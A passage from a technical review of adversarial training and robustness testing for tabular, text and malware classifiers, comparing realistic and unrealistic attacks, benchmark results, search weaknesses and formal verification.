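where D is the straight-line distance and x_near is the closest unaltered record that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the record half as far as that neighbour. They also looked at which features each attack changed.

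| Data | Cosine similarity | Size, proxy attack | Size, feasible attack | Protection from the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Complete |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Complete |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Complete |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

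The malware results fit this account well, since PGD made tiny changes in largely different directions from AIMED's. But direction and size don't explain why protection was complete for botnets and only partial for text. The feasible and infeasible text attacks were about as similar in direction as the botnet attacks on Neris and Virut, and much closer in size. On Neris and Virut, the feasible changes were about four times as large as the infeasible ones.

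For the botnets, PGD training may have protected against FENCE because of which features the two attacks changed. On Neris, both made their largest change to the same one of 756 features, the number of bytes sent through port 443. Once PGD training had made the network rely less on that number, FENCE probably had few other ways to succeed.

For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that TextFooler's examples are more spread out and reach areas that misspellings miss. Their measure of spread was 71.7% higher for TextFooler on positive film reviews, but about 6% higher on non-offensive tweets. The measure adds up each example's distance from the centre instead of averaging, so an attack with more successes can score higher even if its examples are no more varied.

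Comparisons across domains are also unreliable because the researchers measured text changes inside the neural network but measured the other changes in the input features. Near the network's output, any attack that turns a positive review into a negative one must move it towards the negative reviews, so high similarity between two successful attacks is unsurprising. The malware sizes also need checking because the published standard deviation for MoEvA2 is 629.34 around a mean of 0.02, which is impossible for 1,500 values that can't be negative.

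The account is a reasonable hypothesis, but three domains are too few to test it. Only the malware experiment used a random forest, and only that experiment added a fixed batch of attacked examples instead of generating new ones throughout training. Either difference could have contributed to the failure. A better experiment would keep the same model and training method and vary only the direction or size of the proxy's changes.

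### Is unconstrained training enough for tables?

In their 2023 preprint on constrained attacks, Simonetto and colleagues concluded that adversarial training with unconstrained examples is sufficient for tabular networks. They trained three kinds of network on PGD examples that ignored the feasibility rules, then attacked them with CAA, which combines gradient and evolutionary search and enforces the rules.

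| Dataset and network | Ordinary training, under CAA | Hardened, before attack | Hardened, under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | 12.3% | 95.2% | 56.2% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 8.8% | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Phishing, VIME | 49.2% | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Loans, RLN | 0.1% | 70.7% | 66.1% |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 13.5% | 74.5% | 70.8% |
| Loans, VIME | 6.6% | 65.4% | 14.7% |
| Botnet, RLN | 94.0% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
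| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Botnet, VIME | 40.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% |

Two of the loan networks strongly support the conclusion. Before hardening, CAA fooled them on most or nearly all loans, but afterward it lowered their accuracy by less than five percentage points. This is more impressive because the changes used in training were probably smaller than those CAA could make. The training budget was 4/255. If that was an L∞ limit, as is usual for this kind of training, a loan record with 47 columns could move by at most 0.11 in L2 distance, while CAA could move it by 0.5.

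On phishing, however, CAA still fooled the hardened RLN and TabTransformer on around 40% of addresses. The hardened VIME network remained very weak on loans. The table as a whole therefore doesn't support calling training on infeasible attacks "sufficient". The preprint's comparison also has no networks hardened on constrained examples, so we can't tell whether training on feasible attacks would have done better.

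*TabularBench*, the later benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, adds two networks and two datasets. For the three original networks, its phishing results after adversarial training match the preprint's to within about 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that both used the same kind of training. Adversarial training raised accuracy under CAA in 18 of 25 combinations of network and dataset, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five. The largest gain was TabNet's on phishing, from 11.0% to 91.8%. On intensive-care records, the four networks other than TabNet reached at most 66.6%.

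TabNet's gain may have come with more errors on legitimate addresses. Both benchmarks attack only the critical class, and hardening raised TabNet's accuracy on unaltered phishing addresses from 93.4% to 99.5%. The network could now be better at detecting phishing, or it could be labeling more addresses of every kind as phishing. On the loan data, TabNet detected no bad loans after the same training, even without an attack.

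### One detector, two attacks

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) avoids several of these problems by using the same network, data and basic training procedure for both kinds of attack. It studies a detector that converts Windows programs into images and adapts every month to new malware. The researchers trained it against either PGD or MalGuise. PGD slightly changes pixels throughout the image, and the result need not correspond to any working program. MalGuise reroutes the program's function calls through added code that does nothing, and the program still runs.

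To compare the models fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before the attack. They averaged the results over five months and three permitted rates of false alarms:

| Training | PGD success (ε = 8/255) | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, most robust version | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
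| PGD, all six versions | 12.1–100% | 10.2–15.0% | 57.5–69.0% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on PGD greatly improved the detector's score against PGD but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Training on MalGuise more than halved MalGuise's success but did not help against PGD. This supports the idea that training on one attack protects against another only if both change similar features, since PGD spreads its changes across the image and MalGuise makes a few local ones.

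The evidence against PGD training is weaker than it might appear from the table, because MalGuise rarely succeeded even without a defence. Its success rate before hardening had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points across months, so a small benefit from PGD training could have gone unnoticed. The 5.1% figure also comes from testing on the same attack the researchers used for training.

A developer can find out most quickly whether infeasible examples help by running a small trial and then testing the model against several feasible attacks, including at least one not used in training. If the trial fails, generating more examples is unlikely to help. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained on up to four times as many misspelled texts and infeasible malware records without further improvement. They conclude that a proxy that fails on a small scale will never work. Results from two domains and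 a fourfold increase are too limited to show that, but they do suggest changing the attack before trying a larger training run. For PDFs, freezing a handful of features turned a poor proxy into a good one.

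## What is lost when realism is added to an attack?

Testing a hardened model against several feasible attacks takes much more work than running PGD. A feasible attack finds only errors that could occur, but it is also more likely to miss some of them, and testers usually have time to try it on fewer records. Realism also makes scores from different studies harder to compare and proofs of robustness harder to compute.

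### Rules make the search harder

A small example shows how a gradient attack can miss an error that anyone could find by hand. An infected computer has to deliver 12 packets, split equally over its connections. If it opens c connections and sends p packets through each, the rule is c × p = 12. A toy detector flags the traffic when c + p is above 7.5. The computer now uses 2 connections with 6 packets each, and the attacker may change each number by at most 2. Only six combinations satisfy the rule:

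| Connections | Packets in each | Sum | Detector | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | Flags | No |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | Flags | Yes (the original) |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | Passes | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | Passes | No |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | Flags | No |
| 12 | 1 | 13 | Flags | No |

The detector's score rises with the number of connections and the number of packets, so a gradient attack lowers both counts. A first step of 1 gives 1 connection with 5 packets. The detector passes this traffic, but post-hoc filtering discards it because it delivers only 5 packets.

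Projection moves the attack to the nearest valid combination, which is the original, even if the attack lowers both numbers by the full 2. Larger steps and more rounds therefore don't help. An attack that subtracts a penalty of |c × p − 12| does no better. With steps of 1, it goes from (1, 5) to (2, 5), then alternates forever between (3, 6) and (2, 5), which give 18 and 10 packets.

Enumeration finds the error immediately, because only two valid combinations are within the budget and the detector fails to flag one of them. Reaching that combination requires raising the number of connections, but the gradient pointed toward lowering it. A random start at (4, 5) would also have found the error, since the nearest valid combination to that point is (3, 4).

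Search settings also affect measured robustness on real data. When Simonetto and colleagues replaced CAPGD's adaptive step size with a fixed schedule, TabNet's measured robust accuracy on intensive-care records rose from 10.2% to 42.3%. The network, rules and budget were the same, so the 32-point gain in apparent robustness came entirely from a worse search.

A defence can exploit the difficulty of keeping altered records valid. The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues describes one that adds yes-or-no columns computed from existing columns. Genuine records satisfy the new rules automatically, while an attack that ignores them will probably break them. But someone who alters a real application doesn't need to know about the extra columns, because the bank's software fills them in. A test in feature space could therefore show protection that the defence doesn't provide against this attacker.

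### Fewer inputs get tested

In their 2022 study of hardening, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how long each attack took to generate one example:

| Domain | Attack | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS (synonyms) | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler (synonyms) | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE (feasible) | 0.95 | 7.9 |
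| Windows malware | PGD | 0.002 | 1 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | 36 | 18,000 |
| Windows malware | AIMED (feasible) | 45.3 | 22,650 |

Realistic attacks are reportedly 3.8 to 22,650 times slower than unrealistic ones. The largest figure is a poor measure of how much time realism itself adds. AIMED, which produces working programs, took only about a quarter longer than MoEvA2, whose examples didn't resemble working malware. Most of the slowdown probably comes from replacing gradients with an evolutionary search. The slowdown is far smaller when a feasible attack can still use gradients, as FENCE does.

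The practical effect is still large. In a day of computing, AIMED can attack about 1,900 programs and PGD about 43 million. Generating a new example for each of 10,000 programs in each of 10 rounds of adversarial training would take 52 days with AIMED and about 3 minutes with PGD.

Small tests also give imprecise scores. If 5 of 100 attacked programs evade a detector, the true evasion rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11.3%. If 500 of 10,000 do, the range is about 4.6% to 5.4%.

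Adding realism takes human work as well as computing time. Someone, often a domain expert, has to write the rules for an attack such as MoEvA2, and testers have to run malware in a sandbox to avoid infecting their own machines. Dyrmishi and colleagues tended to pick the fastest realistic attack when they had several to choose from, so other realistic attacks may be slower than those in the table.

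The computation an attack needs can limit a test even when the attack enforces no rules. Zeng and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against only one type of model, XGBoost, with three random seeds on one dataset, two on another, one on a third and none on the fourth. Only 18 of the 53 studies in the 2025 review considered an attack's efficiency, and they measured it in different ways, such as by running time or number of queries.

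### Every study writes its own rules

Two tests with the same L_p budget and the same preprocessing search the same set of inputs. Once testers add feasibility rules, the set also depends on which fields they kept, which they froze and which relations they wrote down. Two benchmarks built from the same Lending Club loans differ in almost every respect:

| | *TabularBench* | *FraudBench* |
|---|---|---|
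| Loans in the prepared dataset | 1,220,092 | 1,340,968 |
| Fields before encoding | 28 | 63 |
| Columns after encoding | 47 | 188 |
| Budget | L2 distance of 0.5 | L∞ distance of 0.1 |
| Main score | Share of bad loans still caught | PR-AUC |

A lender can't use these scores to decide whether a network from one benchmark is more robust than one from the other. That would require running both on the same records under the same rules.

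Repeating a test often requires writing new software. The 2025 review found public code for only 21 of 61 attacks, and its 53 studies used 61 different datasets. If the original rules exist only in unpublished code, anyone repeating the test has to guess them from a short description.

### Proofs over feasible inputs

Unlike a failed attack, a verifier can prove that a model has no feasible errors. A verifier is a program that either proves that no input in a given set changes the prediction or finds one that does. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines each check by the original input, the fields that may change, the size of the change and the network. This already covers a mutability mask, because freezing a field narrows its range to a single value and the set to check is still a box.

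Relations between fields make the shape of the feasible set more complicated. The 10,000 loan is one of the easier cases. If the lender fixes the monthly rate at 1% and offers two terms, the instalment is always 0.033214 times the amount over 36 months and 0.022244 times the amount over 60. Feasible loans then lie on two straight lines, which a verifier can check separately. If the rate can also vary, the lines become curved surfaces. A verifier that handles only linear rules must approximate the formula or ignore it. Ignoring it is safe, as it is for certificates, but the verifier may then fail to prove robustness because of an impossible loan.

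A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf. A verifier can find the nearest input with a different prediction by measuring the distance to every box where the prediction differs. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) shows that, for a single tree, this takes time proportional to the tree's size. If linear rules define which records are feasible, the verifier must also check whether each box contains a feasible record, which adds a small problem for each leaf.

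Models such as XGBoost add up the outputs of many trees, so the verifier has to consider combinations of leaves. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many of these require contradictory feature values. Exact verification of such ensembles is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For large ensembles, the 2019 paper instead computes a lower bound on the change needed to alter a prediction. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) introduces VERITAS, a search that gives a usable answer whenever the tester stops it.

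Some verifiers accept extra constraints. The method in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) deletes the branches that no permitted input can reach, tries to solve what remains, and divides the problem into smaller regions. In a test on handwritten digits, the method limited both the largest change to any pixel and the total change to the image. For one image, it showed that no change within both limits would make the model classify the image as a nine.

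Rules can sometimes make verification easier by removing cases the verifier would otherwise have to check. But if one of the rules is false, a proof over feasible inputs leaves out real inputs that a proof over the whole perturbation ball would cover.

### Attackers may outgrow the rules

A rule can be correct when a tester writes it and become wrong later. The phishing dataset in *TabularBench* includes a site's page rank and whether Google lists the site. A tester might freeze both because someone who sets up a new phishing site can't choose them. But a phisher who breaks into an established site inherits its rank and listing. Similarly, the botnet rules limit packets to 1,500 bytes, but some networks allow larger "jumbo" frames.

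Five studies in the 2025 review let the attack change only features that matter little to how the traffic or program works. This helps the altered version keep working, but according to the review, it also shrinks the search space and may weaken the attack. A more inventive attacker might find a way to change one of the excluded features without breaking anything.

Testers can measure how much a model's robustness depends on a frozen field by unfreezing the field and running the attack again. If the success rate rises from 5% to 60%, the model's safety depends on attackers not controlling that field, and the defender should watch for signs that they do. Setting a high price for a change, as Kireev and colleagues did for buying a stolen card, is more flexible than forbidding it, because the tester can lower the price when the change becomes easier.

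### Telling a weak attack from a robust model

The simplest check is to search for longer. Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of generations in the evolutionary part of CAA, with 100 new candidates in each. The table shows robust accuracy at the same distance budget:

| Dataset and network | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
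| Botnet, VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Phishing, STG | 64.5% | 58.0% | 48.2% | 43.7% |
| Phishing, TabNet | 14.0% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 10.5% |

When the attack searches for the usual 100 generations, RLN looks like one of the most robust botnet detectors, but at 200 generations it no longer does. A score is more credible once further searching stops changing it, and the phishing score for STG may still have been falling at 1,000 generations.

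The scores also depend on which part of the search gets more time. Raising the gradient steps from 10 to 100 changed none of the botnet scores, so a tester who varied only that setting would have wrongly concluded that the search had found everything.

The malware models in *TabularBench* need the same check. Simonetto and colleagues called all of them completely robust and left them out of later experiments on defences. But the usual evolutionary search tries only 10,000 candidates, fewer than the dataset's 24,222 columns, so it can't test each column separately.

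STG's botnet score stayed at 95.3% through every search, even with ten times the usual distance budget. To find out why, a tester could remove all restrictions and then restore them one at a time. With no restrictions, an attack can succeed on every record by copying a normal record that the detector passes. If it still fails, the search is broken. If it succeeds until the tester freezes certain columns again, those columns may protect the model.

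A second check compares different kinds of search. On the botnet data, CAPGD found no successful attacks on TabNet, but the graph search BF\* cut its accuracy to 13.0% and MoEvA2 cut it to zero. Across all the datasets and networks, BF\* found only five vulnerable records that CAPGD and MoEvA2 had both missed, and it took up to 418 times as long as CAA. This is good evidence that a third search would add little at this budget, although all three could miss the same vulnerable records.

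Enumeration gives an exact answer when the attacker has few choices. If a borrower can choose an amount in steps of 100 up to 40,000 and one of two terms, there are 800 possible loans, and a computer can test them all for a thousand applicants within minutes. Suppose enumeration finds errors for 200 applicants and the attack finds errors for 150 of them. The attack has missed a quarter of the vulnerable applicants on an easy problem, so a low success rate on a harder one is weak evidence that the model is robust.

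The last check is for hardness inversion, where an attack succeeds less often after a restriction is loosened, even though the true success rate cannot fall. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the distance budget from 1 to 5, robust accuracy rose in 5 of 20 combinations of dataset and network. The largest rise was for STG on the loans, from 38.5% to 48.9%, so CAA must have missed feasible errors on at least 10% of the loans at the larger budget. The TabTransformer loan scores in the table show a similar problem, because the attack succeeds less often as the search gets longer. A tester can avoid such reversals by keeping every success from runs with smaller budgets or shorter searches.

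### Why the restricted attacker found more errors

The *FraudBench* results for the Lending Club loans fail this last check. C1 can produce every feasible record that C2 can, yet Zeng and colleagues counted about 761 more feasible prediction changes for C2, so C1 must have missed at least that many.

Rules that C1 doesn't repair could explain almost all of the shortfall. About 758 of C1's prediction changes broke a rule, and if those had been feasible, the two attacks would have differed by only about three.

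The most likely cause of C1's infeasible records is the rule that an applicant's open accounts can't outnumber their total accounts. C1 repairs the instalment after each step but doesn't enforce this rule, so it can raise the number of open accounts and lower the total until the record is impossible. C2 can't break the rule because both numbers come from credit records, which it freezes. The requirement that each loan has exactly one term is a less likely cause. Borrowers can choose the term, so C2 could presumably change it too, yet all of C2's records were feasible.

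The two attacks could have reached similar totals by changing the predictions for different loans, and freezing fields may also have sent the search in a better direction. Zeng and colleagues' software logs which rules fail, so publishing those logs for C1 would help show whether unrepaired rules explain its lower count. They could also add a repair for the account numbers and run C1 again. If unrepaired rules are the whole explanation, C1's count should rise to at least about C2's level.

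C1 was therefore partly an unconstrained attack with post-hoc filtering, since its search accounted for only one rule but the tester judged the results by several. The check on removing restrictions can reveal this kind of mismatch, but only if the tester counts success the same way for both attacks.

### Ways to limit the losses

Shared rule sets make tests on feasible inputs easier to run and compare. *TabularBench* lets users write rules in a readable form, load each dataset with its rules, and score a model with a single command. It also supplies 70 trained models per dataset, so researchers can test new attacks on the same models. The benchmark covers only two-class problems, because Simonetto and colleagues found no public datasets with suitable rules for other problems. One incorrect rule affects every score on the leaderboard, so published scores should name the version of the rules,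 and the maintainers should rerun old models when they correct a rule.

Hybrid searches recover some of the lost speed by running a slow attack only on the hard records. A tester can use the time saved for a longer search or more records. The 2025 review found limited evidence that hybrid attacks consistently beat strong single attacks. CAA's advantage is easier to justify than most because it keeps the successes of both its components. Its success still depends on those components, though, and adding a second gradient attack wouldn't help on data where gradients don't guide the search.

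Testers can also report constrained and unconstrained results together and state the success criterion for each. If a model fails only the unconstrained attack, either the rules protect it or the constrained search was too weak, and the checks above can help tell which. If it fails only the constrained attack, and both attacks had the same budget, either the unconstrained search missed an error or the tester discarded it.

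A proof gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, while an attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a verifier proves that a model classifies 40% of records correctly throughout the ball, and the best constrained attack with the same budget leaves 70% correct. Accuracy under the worst feasible attack within that budget is then between 40% and 70%. A better search can lower the upper bound, and a verifier that accounts for the feasibility rules can raise the lower bound.
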